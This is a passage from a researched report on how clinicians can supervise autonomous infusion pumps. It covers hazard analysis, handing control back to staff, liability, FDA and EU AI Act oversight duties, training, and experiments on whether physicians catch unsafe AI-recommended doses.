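Between May and November 2019, Sujan's team interviewed four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four regulators. The staff included managers and IT specialists, and *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026), a review of qualitative studies, counts only four nurses and two pharmacists among the 26 participants. Participants were commenting on a pump that the researchers had described to them, and had no experience of supervising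 it. Such interviews can identify hazards that experienced people find plausible and training that they think they would need, but they cannot show how often a hazard would arise or whether nurses who expect to become complacent would do so.

Hospitals generally do not yet have the equipment in the scenario. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 9% to 15% of US hospitals have linked their pumps to electronic patient records. Without that link, even the automated version could not account for the steroids.

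### Three ways of looking for hazards

The project's three methods identify different kinds of problems. In the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), analysts break work into functions, such as ordering a drug or checking a line, and examine how ordinary variation in one function affects the others. In the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach (SHERPA), they go through a task step by step and identify the errors a person could make at each step, such as leaving it out or doing the right thing to the wrong object. In a bow-tie analysis, they draw a diagram with one dangerous event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, and mark the barriers that should block each path.

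Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, applied FRAM to the unit's existing manual practice. They met about once a month from September 2018 to May 2019 and mapped 38 functions. They found several points where staff departed from the official sequence for good reasons. In an emergency, for example, a doctor may order a drug aloud. The nurse gives it and must then also make sure that the doctor writes the prescription. A nurse may also keep an infusion going past the end of its order when no doctor is free to renew it.

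A SHERPA analysis would tend to list both as errors, because the nurse has given a drug without a written order. Furniss and colleagues deliberately left such error types out of their analysis to study what purpose the variation served. Their finding matters for the automated pump because it starts only when the barcodes match, and if the doctor gave the order aloud, there is no prescription to match. Designers would have to give nurses a way to bypass the check, and nurses would have to learn when to use it.

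SHERPA is better suited to finding simple slips. For example, staff disconnect all but the most critical infusions when a patient goes for a CT scan. An analyst who goes through the steps one at a time soon sees that someone could forget to reconnect the insulin or could connect it to the wrong line.

A bow-tie diagram can expose a weakness that involves no human error. Suppose the dangerous event is low blood sugar and the cause is a glucose sensor that reads too high. The pump gives too much insulin, and a low-sugar alarm that relies on the same sensor stays silent, so one fault defeats two protections. The best remaining barrier is a blood test on separate equipment, because many intensive care patients are sedated and cannot say they feel unwell. A supervisor therefore needs to know when to distrust a normal reading and order that test. The scan and faulty sensor examples illustrate the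 methods and do not come from the project's own analyses.

None of these methods shows how often a problem occurs unless someone supplies counts. Furniss and colleagues relied on clinicians who belonged to the research team and worked on the unit. That is a good way to learn that nurses sometimes start a drug before the second nurse has checked it, but a hospital cannot use it to find out whether this happens once a week or ten times a day.

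### What nurses learn from adjusting the pump

Several interviewees expected an autonomous pump to save staff time. A nurse from the unit doubted this. Nurses change the rate while they are assessing the patient anyway, so automating the change "would probably only free up seconds", the nurse said. During those visits, nurses also talk to the patient, look at them and check the other pumps. Sujan and colleagues point out that clinicians build their awareness of the patient partly through such manual tasks.

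Automating the diabetic patient's insulin could remove a warning that the nurse gets from adjusting it by hand. If the nurse raises the insulin at midnight, two o'clock and four o'clock, by the third change the nurse has a reason to wonder why the patient needs so much. A worsening infection can make the body respond less to insulin, so the sepsis may be getting worse. If an autonomous pump made the same increases, the nurse would have to look for the warning in the infusion rate, as with the bleeding patient on the blood-pressure pump.

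The drug delivery display that FDA recommends would restore some of this awareness, but it would not replace what the nurse notices at the bedside. The same nurse said that you can sometimes tell just by looking at a patient that the day will end badly. The interviews did not test how often such judgements are right, but a pump that measures only blood sugar cannot make them.

Other routine tasks have similar side benefits. Hospital rules on this unit require a second nurse to check an infusion before it starts, and Furniss and colleagues found that the two nurses often do the check together instead of independently. Checking together is a weaker test of the first nurse's work, but it lets the nurses discuss the patient and see how a colleague is coping. It may also be one of the main times when anyone goes through every item with a nurse who is learning to give a high-risk drug. A barcode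 scanner could take over matching the syringe to the prescription, but the unit would then need to find another time for conversation and teaching.

How much awareness a nurse keeps probably depends on where the nurse goes once the pump makes the adjustments. All four former patients said they valued nurses' company, and Sujan and colleagues warn that automation could draw staff away from the bedside. If the hospital gives each nurse a second patient, the nurse no longer makes the adjustments and also spends much less time near the first patient, and so may lose much more awareness than a nurse who stays at the bedside.

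This remains a prediction based on how nurses describe their work. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, found that the studies it covered rarely discussed deskilling or out-of-the-loop problems and had not systematically evaluated either by following clinicians from the time the automation arrived.

### Handing control back

An autonomous pump will sometimes have to return control to a person. The SAM project divided this handover into design questions: when the pump should hand over control, to whom, what information it should pass on and how, and what it should do if nobody responds.

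A member of the hospital's education staff explained why it is difficult to decide when the pump should alert the nurse. Suppose the regimen allows up to 4 ml of insulin an hour. The pump has reached 4, but after 15 minutes the blood sugar is still 25, several times the normal level. The pump could go to 6, then 8, then 12 before reporting a problem. If it alerts the nurse at 4, it will do so for many patients who just need more insulin. Sujan and colleagues cite an estimate that an intensive care professional can be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, so extra alerts are likely to slow the response to all of them. If the pump waits until 12, the nurse takes over a patient who is already on a large dose that nobody has investigated.

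It might be better for the pump to alert the nurse when it has raised the dose twice and the blood sugar has not fallen, rather than when the rate reaches a limit. That is closer to what worried the educator. Someone would still have to decide how many increases to allow and how long to wait after each.

Even on a unit with one nurse per patient, the usual nurse may not be available to receive the handover. Furniss and colleagues describe how emergencies, breaks and requests to check a colleague's infusion take nurses away from the bedside. A neighbouring or "floating" nurse then covers for them, and doctors may be on another ward. The first person to reach the pump may therefore know little about the patient and need more information from the handover than the usual nurse would.

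The new supervisor needs the recent history of the blood sugar and the infusion rate, the total dose and the reason for the handover, as well as the current readings. If the screen shows only a blood sugar of 9 and a rate of 4 ml an hour, the supervisor can't tell whether the rate has been steady all night or has doubled in the last hour.

The nurse may also have information that the pump lacks. The educator listed several things that could affect this patient's blood sugar, including steroids, adrenaline, starting or stopping the feed, and whether the patient's other drugs came dissolved in a sugar solution. If the pump's software detects an apparent failure to respond to insulin, a nurse who has just changed one of those drugs might be able to explain it in seconds.

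Nurses hand over at the end of a shift using a prepared sheet, and they can ask each other questions. Furniss and colleagues note that the handover works as a safety check because staff review the patient's prescriptions, infusions and results. A nurse who gets an alarm followed by a screen of numbers can't ask questions in the same way. Sujan and colleagues suggest that a useful explanation may need to be a dialogue in which the user can question the system's decisions. That would suit a nurse reviewing a puzzling trend, but one whose patient is deteriorating may have time for only one or two questions.

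If nobody answers, the pump could keep the last rate, switch to a preset one or stop. With insulin, stopping lets blood sugar rise, while continuing can push it dangerously low if the feed has stopped. With norepinephrine, stopping can make blood pressure collapse within minutes. So no single fallback mode would be safe for every drug. According to Furniss and colleagues, a patient can be on 10 to 20 infusions at once, so a nurse might have to remember different fallback behaviour for different pumps on the same stand.

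Handovers would also happen when the equipment is working. Each CT scan for which staff disconnect the insulin would involve two handovers, one when they take the patient off the pump and another when they reconnect it. These would give nurses regular practice with the controls but would not teach them to diagnose a patient who is failing to respond.

### Using a device and supervising it

The SAM project concluded that clinicians would supervise the pump as well as use it. One technology developer told Sujan and colleagues that training staff for this would be almost like training someone to monitor a nuclear power plant from a control room. The developer thought the teaching methods might stay the same but the content would be quite different.

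Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, found the same distinction in a separate group of people, through 40 interviews with 35 participants in English healthcare between August 2019 and August 2021. One participant, a human factors expert, contrasted "how to use a device versus how to supervise a system". Someone using an ordinary pump mainly has to give it the correct instructions, but a supervisor must also judge actions that nobody specifically requested.

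Macrae recruited only people with practical involvement in healthcare AI, so their accounts have a firmer basis than reactions to an imagined pump. But 17 of the 35 participants worked in regulation or national governance, and only six were clinicians. They most often referred to software that reads medical images, where the supervisor usually checks a finished result. Macrae notes that real-time human monitoring is less of a concern in many healthcare settings than in driving. His findings are therefore more useful for understanding what organisations owe their supervisors than for deciding how a nurse should watch a pump.

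Macrae calls one of the risks "supervisory degradation", by which he means inadequate organisational arrangements for supporting and assuring supervision, rather than a decline in the supervisor. A hospital could create this problem on the first day by installing a pump without giving its nurses the training or authority to overrule it. His remedy, "supervisory support", includes education, ways to override the system and monitoring of whether supervision is working. One clinician wanted staff to learn "how to read an AI" as a basic skill, alongside reading an X-ray.

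The SAM project identified three training needs: core clinical skills, a baseline understanding of AI, and knowledge of its limits. For the insulin pump, the core skills include calculating doses, taking and interpreting blood sugar tests, and adjusting the infusion. Participants said they had seen colleagues' skills deteriorate after earlier systems arrived. These first-hand accounts rely on memory, and the interviews included no tests of skill.

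A baseline understanding would cover which measurements the pump uses, how it changes the dose and what it can find in the patient's record. Staff would also need to know its limits in some detail, because a system's signs of confidence can mislead them. One developer told Macrae that neural networks, a common type of AI, can report high confidence when they are wrong. A pump that handed over control only when its confidence was low would miss those cases. A regulator gave the example of software that recognises 100 abnormalities but does not recognise "normal", so a scan with no findings may still show disease. Similarly, a diabetic patient whose blood sugar is on target may still be unwell.

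The SAM project argued for AI specialist nurses because a hospital cannot expect everyone to have expert knowledge. The human factors expert in Macrae's study also proposed an "AI nurse" to supervise these systems. A specialist could check how staff have configured the pumps, review cases in which control passed between the software and staff, and teach colleagues what the software cannot detect.

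Having a specialist on hand at all hours would be expensive, because each post would take 168 hours a week, or about four and a half full-time nurses working 37.5 hours each, before holidays and sickness. Even then, an alarm would usually reach the bedside nurse first, and with some drugs there would be no time to wait for help. The specialist role therefore seems better suited to preparation and review than to emergencies, and every bedside nurse would still need the three kinds of training.

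For *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 clinical stakeholders about software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. They argue that AI should be built into the safeguards staff already use, rather than treated as a separate entity that people have to verify. On the SAM unit, nurses reported checking infusions every hour, so a review of the insulin trend could become part of that check. This would require no new staff position and would bring the nurse back to the bedside regularly. The review would still help little unless the nurse knew what an unusual trend looked like.

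### Who gets the blame

A nurse in the SAM interviews imagined a patient dying because the pump had stopped giving noradrenaline (norepinephrine). The nurse asked whether it would be good enough to tell the coroner that the pump had given no warning, and said, "It's my pin number, it's still my patient," referring to the nurse's number on the UK professional register.

Others shared the concern. A hospital staff member felt that the clinician would ultimately be responsible for safe care, because it was unclear to whom an AI system would answer. A participant from the technology development group thought that clinicians would bear responsibility almost by default unless they could prove otherwise. These are expectations about future investigations, and Sujan and colleagues did not examine how courts or regulators had decided real cases. They do suggest that the worry may make clinicians less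 willing to trust and accept the technology, which could affect care.

Some developers also rely on the supervisor to make the system safe. One told Macrae that the risks were currently minimal because "no one is going to deploy AI without supervision". Clinicians in the same study replied that some areas, such as radiology, have organised ways of catching errors, but others do not. If a manufacturer relies on supervision for safety and the hospital does little to support it, the nurse can be held responsible for a safeguard that neither the manufacturer nor the hospital made workable.

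Several participants in the SAM interviews expected AI systems to log every action, which would make investigations less dependent on memory. But a log showing that nobody responded to the pump's 03:10 alarm until 03:25 would probably not show that the nurse was helping with an emergency two beds away. An investigator who had only that log could easily mistake a staffing problem for carelessness.

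Having the pump record who accepted each handover would make responsibility clearer, but it could be unfair to a nurse who pressed "accept" to silence an alarm and may not have understood the situation. The record would be more useful if it also included what the screen showed at the time and how long the nurse had to act.

Investigators would need the manufacturer's help to find out why the pump behaved as it did. Participants thought companies might delay an investigation to protect their reputation and sales. One developer expected companies to share test data if a court case required it, but not to make it public from the start, and said that sharing valuable training data could be even harder.

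## What regulators say a supervisor must know

The people Sujan and colleagues interviewed described training needs in broad terms. Regulators have drawn up more exact lists, including a detailed one from FDA for closed-loop devices. Such lists show what officials and the experts they consulted think a supervisor needs, but not whether the training works. FDA drew on a 2015 workshop with manufacturers, clinicians and academics, and on its dealings with companies designing these devices. It cites no trial of the training it recommends.

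In February 2026, FDA still listed the September 2023 version as final. A cover note added since then covers a new rule on manufacturers' quality systems and doesn't change the advice about users. Al-Faruque (2023), in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*, reports that between the 2021 draft and the final text, FDA added sensor failure and calibration drift to the risks after Medtronic and GE asked for them. A drifting sensor is harder for a supervisor to spot than one that has fallen off, because it loses accuracy gradually and its readings stay plausible.

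### FDA's list

The FDA connects four use-related hazards with the user's change in role from acting to mostly watching: complacency, automation bias, loss of situation awareness and skill degradation. Its definition of skill degradation covers decision-making as well as manual skills, so it applies to a nurse who can still set a pump by hand but no longer knows what rate the patient needs.

FDA also lists what training should leave users understanding. The right-hand column applies each item to the blood-pressure pump.

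| What FDA wants users to understand | What it means for the blood-pressure pump |
|---|---|
| The device's role in the patient's care | It holds one pressure with one drug and does not look for the cause of a fall |
| Conditions that affect its performance | A kinked catheter, blood loss, a change of position, other drugs |
| How to configure and operate it | Setting the target and the limits, and checking the signal first |
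| Its modes, including those it enters by itself | When it changes to a fixed rate, and what that rate is |
| How to leave automation | Which control to use, and what the pump delivers afterwards |
| Signs that control is near its limits | A rate close to the maximum, or a pressure that no longer responds |
| What to do about errors and warnings | What each alarm means and how to fix the usual causes |
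| How to respond to unexpected mistakes in using the automation | Discovering that the pump has not been in the mode the nurse assumed |

A supervisor needs to know which mode the device is in and what makes it change. Suppose a loose pressure sensor has put the pump into its fixed-rate fallback mode. A colleague reconnects the sensor, and the pressure reappears on the screen. Depending on its design, the pump might then resume automatic control or wait for someone to confirm. A nurse who guesses wrong will either leave the patient on a fixed dose that nobody is adjusting or add drug by hand while the controller is also adding it. FDA therefore recommends that the display show the current mode and explain why it changed.

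FDA says a user might leave automation, for example, because the treatment seems unexpected or inappropriate for the clinical situation. This can happen without an alarm. The user has to know what treatment would have been appropriate, and a course on the pump's controls will not teach that. FDA asks manufacturers to consider users' existing training, but its list does not include dosing by hand, even though skill degradation is one of the four hazards it identifies.

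### The pump is at its maximum and the pressure does not rise

FDA wants users to recognise when control is *nearing* its limits, which is earlier than the moment the pump reaches them. Suppose a pump can deliver at most 60 mL/h. At ten o'clock it is giving 35 mL/h and at half past it is giving 55, with 130 mmHg on the screen throughout. Only 5 mL/h remains in reserve:

*growth in need = 20 mL/h in 30 minutes, or about 0.67 mL/h each minute*

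*time left = 5 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 7.5 minutes*

A supervisor who watches only the pressure sees a stable patient until that time runs out.

Suppose nobody acts and the pump reaches its maximum rate of 60 mL/h, with the pressure at 95 mmHg for the past three minutes. The rate no longer reflects the pressure, because the pump would also run at 60 if the pressure were 115 or 70. The supervisor has to notice that the rate is at its maximum, how long it has been there, that the pressure is not responding, and whether the rate climbed slowly or jumped. A slow climb suggests a growing need for the drug, while a sudden jump may mean an equipment fault, although a patient can also start bleeding suddenly.

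The fault could lie in the measurement, in the delivery of the drug or in the patient:

| Explanation | What may point to it | Quick check | If the pump carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reading is wrong because the catheter is kinked or clotted, or the signal has frozen | A flattened or unchanging pressure wave, a strong pulse | Arm cuff | The true pressure may climb dangerously while the screen still shows 95 |
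| The drug is not arriving because of an empty syringe, a closed tap or a loose connection | A sudden rise in the rate after someone moved the patient or changed a syringe | Follow the line from the pump to the vein | The patient gets little or no drug while the screen shows a full dose |
| The patient is not responding because of bleeding, a deep anaesthetic or a severe allergic reaction | A slow rise in the rate, a fast heartbeat, blood in the drains, a drug just given | Examine the patient and ask the surgeon | The drug may delay a collapse, but the cause remains |

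A transducer at the wrong height explains this less well, because it shifts every reading by about the same amount and the displayed reading would still rise as the drug took effect.

FDA leaves the clinical response to manufacturers and clinicians, so the order given here is an illustration, not a treatment protocol. The supervisor first assumes the low pressure is real, feels for a pulse, calls for help and starts a cuff reading, which does not depend on the catheter. While the cuff inflates, they trace the drug line by hand from the syringe to the patient. These checks should take about a minute and do much to distinguish the three explanations.

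If the cuff shows a normal or high pressure, the supervisor must take the pump out of automatic control, or it will keep giving the maximum dose in response to a false reading. They then reduce the drug by hand, guided by the cuff. If the pressure really is low and the line has a fault, they repair the line carefully, because drug that has built up behind a blockage can reach the patient all at once.

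If the blood pressure is low and the line is sound, switching to manual dosing achieves little because the pump is already dosing at its limit. The supervisor should work on the cause instead, which may require giving blood or fluid, reducing the anaesthetic or treating an allergic reaction. Stopping the pump on reflex or raising its limit before the cuff reading is ready would be dangerous.

The danger may continue after the pressure recovers. FDA tells manufacturers to consider errors that arise when a pump reaches its maximum flow. A PID controller adds up past differences between the target and actual pressure, and this sum keeps growing while the pump is stuck at its limit. Five minutes at 20 mmHg below target adds 100 mmHg-minutes. Unless the engineers have limited the sum, it clears only after an equal error above target, such as five minutes at 20 mmHg too high. The patient's pressure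 may therefore overshoot just as staff relax. A supervisor needs to know beforehand whether the pump behaves this way, because it is hard to find out during an emergency.

### Explaining the device to its user

The manufacturer is the obvious source of that information. FDA refers manufacturers to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for developing closed-loop controllers, and cites its 2020 edition for alarms, fallback modes, data logging and instructions for use. Drawing on the standard, FDA also wants the instructions to give users a mental model of the device. They should describe how it operates so that users can understand when it is reaching its limits, what hazard might follow and what to do about it.

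Such a description differs from a technical specification. It would tell a nurse that the pump measures only systolic pressure, gives more drug whenever that pressure is low, whatever the cause, and cannot exceed 60 mL/h. From those facts, the nurse could work out why a bleeding patient can have a normal pressure and a rising dose. The three constants in a PID controller would satisfy an engineer but would not help the nurse work this out.

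FDA would also have the labelling state how long the device takes to reach its target and under what conditions the manufacturer has validated it. Supervisors can use the response time to judge when the device is taking too long. If the pump normally corrects a fall within two minutes, three minutes at maximum rate without a response is already unusual. Knowing the validated conditions helps them recognise when they are relying on the pump in a situation that nobody has tested.

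Even a good description in a manual doesn't ensure that users learn what it describes. FDA separately asks manufacturers to validate that users understand how the device enters and leaves its modes and what they have to do at those times.

### Showing that the user is an adequate safeguard

If a device's labelling tells users to recognise a developing danger and step in, FDA does not accept the instruction alone. It wants results from human factors testing, meaning tests of how people use the device, to show that relying on users adequately controls the risk. For example, a manufacturer that tells users to assess the patient and intervene when a pump reaches its maximum rate would need such results.

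For the blood-pressure pump, a manufacturer could connect the real pump to a computer model of a patient, which FDA calls hardware-in-the-loop testing. Nurses or anaesthetists would first receive the same training hospitals would give. After a long uneventful period, the simulated patient would start to bleed. The testers would record whether each participant noticed, how long it took and whether they responded correctly. The testers would need to set the time limit beforehand, based on how quickly the patient would come to harm.

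The guidance sets no pass mark, and a small test cannot establish much about a rare failure. If 15 nurses took part and all 15 responded correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%, using a 95% confidence limit:

*1 − 0.05^(1/15) ≈ 0.18*

The manufacturer would need to test 59 participants with no failures to show, by the same method, that fewer than 5% would fail. Whether 5% is acceptable depends on how often the pump needs a supervisor to intervene and what other safeguards exist.

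FDA recognises another weakness of simulation. Mistakes caused by automation are hard to predict before people use the device in realistic conditions, and participants in a test probably expect something to go wrong. FDA suggests testing during clinical use where simulation is not enough, and collecting data on how users respond when faults occur in clinical studies. But serious faults should be rare in a clinical study, and researchers cannot make a patient bleed to test whether a nurse notices. A manufacturer will therefore struggle to study many failures in realistic conditions.

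The evidence is also limited because participants have just finished their training. Their performance may be a fair guide to the first week of use, but it does not measure how they would perform after two years in which the pump has done nearly all the dosing. A device could pass this test and still cause the skill degradation that FDA lists as a hazard.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The FDA only makes recommendations, but the European Union legally requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its AI Act of 2024 divides that responsibility between the provider, usually the manufacturer, and the deployer, here the hospital.

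Article 14 is about designing the system so that people can oversee it. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* page also covers deciding not to use the system, overriding its output, and using a stop button or similar procedure to halt it "in a safe state". The stop control on a norepinephrine pump would have to end the automatic adjustments but keep the drug running at a known rate, because simply halting the pump is not safe.

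Article 26 requires deployers, in this case hospitals, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). A nurse who understands the pump but needs a doctor's permission to override it lacks the authority, while one who has the authority but is also caring for six other patients may lack the support. The article leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff, so it does not set a maximum number of patients per nurse.

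*Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also discusses how hard it is to enforce a duty to make people aware of the bias. An inspector can check that the training slides warn about overtrust, but would have trouble checking whether a nurse is still aware of it at four in the morning. Awareness may not be enough anyway, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. The duties to provide authority and support look more promising because they can change the conditions the nurse works in.

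Some closed-loop devices may not be subject to these duties. A pump that follows a fixed formula written by engineers may not count as an AI system under the Act, while one that learned its dosing from patient data would. FDA's guidance deals fully with conventional controllers but does not aim to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and the agency advises manufacturers to discuss such designs with it. A hospital that bought both kinds of pump could therefore have more detailed guidance for the fixed-formula pump but stronger legal duties for the one that learned from data, even though the nurse's task would be much the same with each.

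### What changed in 2026

The European Union's oversight duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and set 2 August 2028 as the date they start to apply to high-risk AI in products covered by existing safety laws, including medical devices. The previous date was 2 August 2027, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Lawmakers said the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

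Medical devices remain under the AI Act's high-risk rules despite lobbying by their manufacturers. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI received an exemption and medical devices did not. The association wanted a single route to compliance through the existing medical device laws.

It may still get part of what it wanted. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing European Union product laws give protection equal to or better than the AI Act's, and it may limit some of the Act's requirements in those cases. The Commission could limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so manufacturers' oversight duties could shrink while hospitals kept theirs in full.

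Systems on the market before August 2028 come under the Act's new high-risk duties only if their design later changes significantly. The cutoff depends on when the first unit of a model went on sale, so a hospital could buy a new pump of an old model in 2029 without those duties applying to it. Systems intended for use by public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

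The Omnibus weakened a separate duty that was already in force. Article 4 had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy", a general understanding of such systems. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers reasoned that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small ones.

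That reasoning makes more sense for a small firm using a chatbot than for an intensive care unit. But for a patient on an automated pump, Article 26 matters more than Article 4, because it requires the person assigned to oversight to *have* the necessary competence. The Omnibus left that requirement unchanged, but it does not apply until August 2028. Until then, European hospitals are bound by the weaker duty in Article 4 and by other laws on medical devices and professional conduct.

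### Product-specific training in the NHS

In Britain, the law on medical devices does not directly require hospitals to train staff on a particular product. The NHS's *General staff training and product-specific user training for digital healthcare technologies*, last reviewed in December 2023, treats such training as best practice. The training becomes a legal duty under health and safety legislation if the developer determines that the device needs trained users to meet its safety requirements.

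The NHS advises hospitals to agree the training content with the developer and adapt it to the people and the ward, taking account of how much human oversight the technology will have. It sensibly aims for "appropriate confidence" rather than as much confidence as possible. To evaluate the training, it suggests tools such as surveys and written feedback. These can show whether nurses feel ready, and a survey with factual questions could test what they know, but neither would show whether a nurse notices a rising infusion rate while looking after another patient. The FDA asks for more. It wants the manufacturer's training plan to demonstrate and document that users are competent after training.

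Health Education England, which was responsible for training NHS staff, published a fuller list of what users of a particular AI product should know. The list covers when the product is likely to be wrong, the consequences of false alarms and missed cases, the clinician's legal liability, and what to do when the AI's output conflicts with clinical intuition. Its interviewees said that most users relied on the vendor for training, and the agency found no standards or regulations for what that training should contain.

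Its list suits software that gives advice. The clinician learns to weigh a prediction against other evidence and explain it to the patient. The list omits fallback modes, taking over treatment by hand and returning control to the device, all central to supervising a pump. FDA covers the modes and the transfer of control but has less on liability and talking to patients. A hospital writing a course for closed-loop pumps would need both lists, plus practice in manual dosing, which neither includes.

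### Devices too fast to supervise

All these documents assume that a person can follow what the device is doing well enough to step in. The chapter *Artificial Intelligence*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, disputes this for some devices. In its example, a surgeon overseeing a machine-learning robot for eye surgery may lack the information and decision-making capacity to correct the robot in time, and a late or mistaken intervention could do more harm than none. The chapter recommends combining continuous oversight with periodic review of results for individual patients or groups of patients. If continuous oversight cannot change the outcome for the patient being operated on, people have real control only through the later review.

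The objection is right about individual actions. Even the blood-pressure pump in the trial by Rinehart and colleagues changed its rate nearly five times a minute, too often for anyone to judge each change. But harm often develops more slowly than the device acts. If a bleed takes half an hour to exhaust the pump's reserve, the supervisor has time to notice the trend without checking each of the nearly 150 adjustments. The supervisor of such a device needs to judge the target, the total dose and the direction of change.

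The eye robot may cause harm in a fraction of a second. The surgeon can still decide whether to start, set the boundaries of the movement and stop between steps, but protection during the movement has to come from limits built into the machine. The testing that FDA demands helps to show whether trained users can respond in time. If they cannot, the manufacturer cannot count them as an adequate safeguard and has to find another.

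Retrospective review remains useful for both devices and requires its own skills. FDA recommends that devices log mode changes and the number of times clinicians intervened. Someone who reads the logs from 200 operations might find that one model of pump often reaches its maximum rate, or that staff respond more slowly at night. A nurse with one patient could not see these patterns. However, the review protects only later patients, because it happens after treatment.

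### Keeping competence up to date

Competence can fade after training, but the official documents say little about rechecking it. FDA asks manufacturers to show that users are competent after training but sets no date for retesting them. The NHS page recommends evaluating knowledge and confidence but doesn't say how often to repeat the evaluation. Health Education England wants hospitals to update their courses when the product changes, which keeps the teaching current but doesn't test whether people remember it.

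Article 26 comes closest to a requirement to stay competent. Overseers must have the necessary competence, so a hospital that keeps someone in the role after their skill has faded would arguably be in breach. The article prescribes no test or schedule for reassessment, so the hospital has to decide how to check that its overseers are still competent.

None of these documents requires supervisors to have recently done the device's task by hand. A nurse could pass the manufacturer's course and then supervise pumps for three years without ever dosing a vasopressor manually, and this would be consistent with the FDA and NHS advice on training.

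## Experiments: do clinicians notice when the automation is wrong?

A nurse who has completed every course that regulators recommend can still miss a pump's mistake. Researchers can measure how often clinicians miss such mistakes by making an automated system err on purpose and counting how many catch the error. Most of these experiments have tested software that gives advice, and very few have tested devices that treat patients by themselves.

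### Closed-loop devices

The simulated bleed described earlier would be the most useful experiment for the blood-pressure pump. Researchers do not seem to have published such a test for closed-loop anaesthesia or fluid devices. It is less certain that none has been published for ventilators and blood-pressure pumps.

Many trials have tested the devices themselves. Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* describes a meta-analysis of 17 randomised trials, with 1,898 patients, that compared closed-loop control of an anaesthetic with dosing by a clinician. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, an automated system did no worse than anaesthesiologists at controlling sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation. Such trials compare the device with the clinician, often by how long each keeps the patient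 in the target range, so a device can do well in them even if nobody would notice it going wrong.

Engineers usually test faults without a clinician supervising the device. In *Evaluation of a novel closed-loop fluid-administration system based on dynamic predictors*, a controller kept working when researchers gave it an unreliable measure of how simulated patients would respond to fluid. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems* lists five ways of testing these devices: computer simulation, bench tests with real hardware, animals, healthy volunteers and clinical trials. None is designed to measure whether a clinician catches a failure. According to *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection*, developers have also paid minimal attention to handovers between automated and manual modes at the start and end of an anaesthetic.

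The closest evidence on hidden device faults comes from teaching exercises about hacking. *Clinical Cybersecurity Training Through Novel High-Fidelity Simulations* describes three scenarios in which a compromised medical device was harming a simulated patient. The clinicians did not recognise the device as the cause. This suggests that clinicians look for a cause in the patient before they suspect the equipment. The exercises cannot establish how often clinicians would miss an ordinary sensor fault, because hacking is an unusual explanation for a sick patient.

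A proper experiment is feasible. Waldrop, Murray and Boulet (2009), in *Management of Anesthesia Equipment Failure*, found that simulated equipment failures were a reliable way to assess anaesthesia residents. The experiment would also need to score what clinicians do after noticing the problem, because an expert who realises that the pump has failed may still treat the patient imperfectly. In *Simulation-based Assessment of the Management of Critical Events*, a 2017 study of simulated emergencies, board-certified anaesthesiologists completed about 80% of the critical steps, and about a quarter received a low overall rating.

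### An unsafe dose in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) came closer to live supervision than most experiments. In it, 38 intensive care physicians worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physicians examined the patient, chose an hourly dose of fluid and norepinephrine, and then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system. They could revise their own dose, and said whether they would stop the recommended one if a machine were about to give it automatically.

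The researchers had written the six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One of the unsafe ones was to give much more vasopressor to a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92% also includes cases in which a physician did not stop an unsafe dose but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reasonably assume that a senior colleague would usually have rejected the dose, but no senior colleague took part.

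The scoring method from Gan and Gan's model takes account of the safe doses that physicians stopped. Since 29% of safe doses crossed the physicians' threshold for stopping, the threshold lies 0.55 above the average safe dose. Since 83% of unsafe doses crossed it, the average unsafe dose lies another 0.95 higher:

*d′ = 0.55 + 0.95 ≈ 1.5*

A sensitivity of 1.5 is much better than guessing, but it leaves considerable overlap between safe and unsafe doses. The physicians caught most of the unsafe doses partly because they stopped so many doses overall. The calculation is rough because it pools 38 people who may have used different thresholds. The physicians may also have stopped some "safe" doses out of honest disagreement, since their own first choices for the same patient varied widely.

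Several features of the experiment made the errors easier to catch. The physicians had no time limit, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system in live patient care. They had committed to their own dose before they saw the system's, so an extreme recommendation stood out. The researchers also asked them directly whether they would stop the system. A nurse beside a blood-pressure pump has usually not worked out a dose, and nobody asks the nurse every few minutes whether the pump should continue.

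Rejecting a dose did not make the physicians immune to it. They changed their own prescription in 105 of the 228 trials. Festor and colleagues measured the influence of the advice as a fraction:

*influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (advised dose − first dose)*

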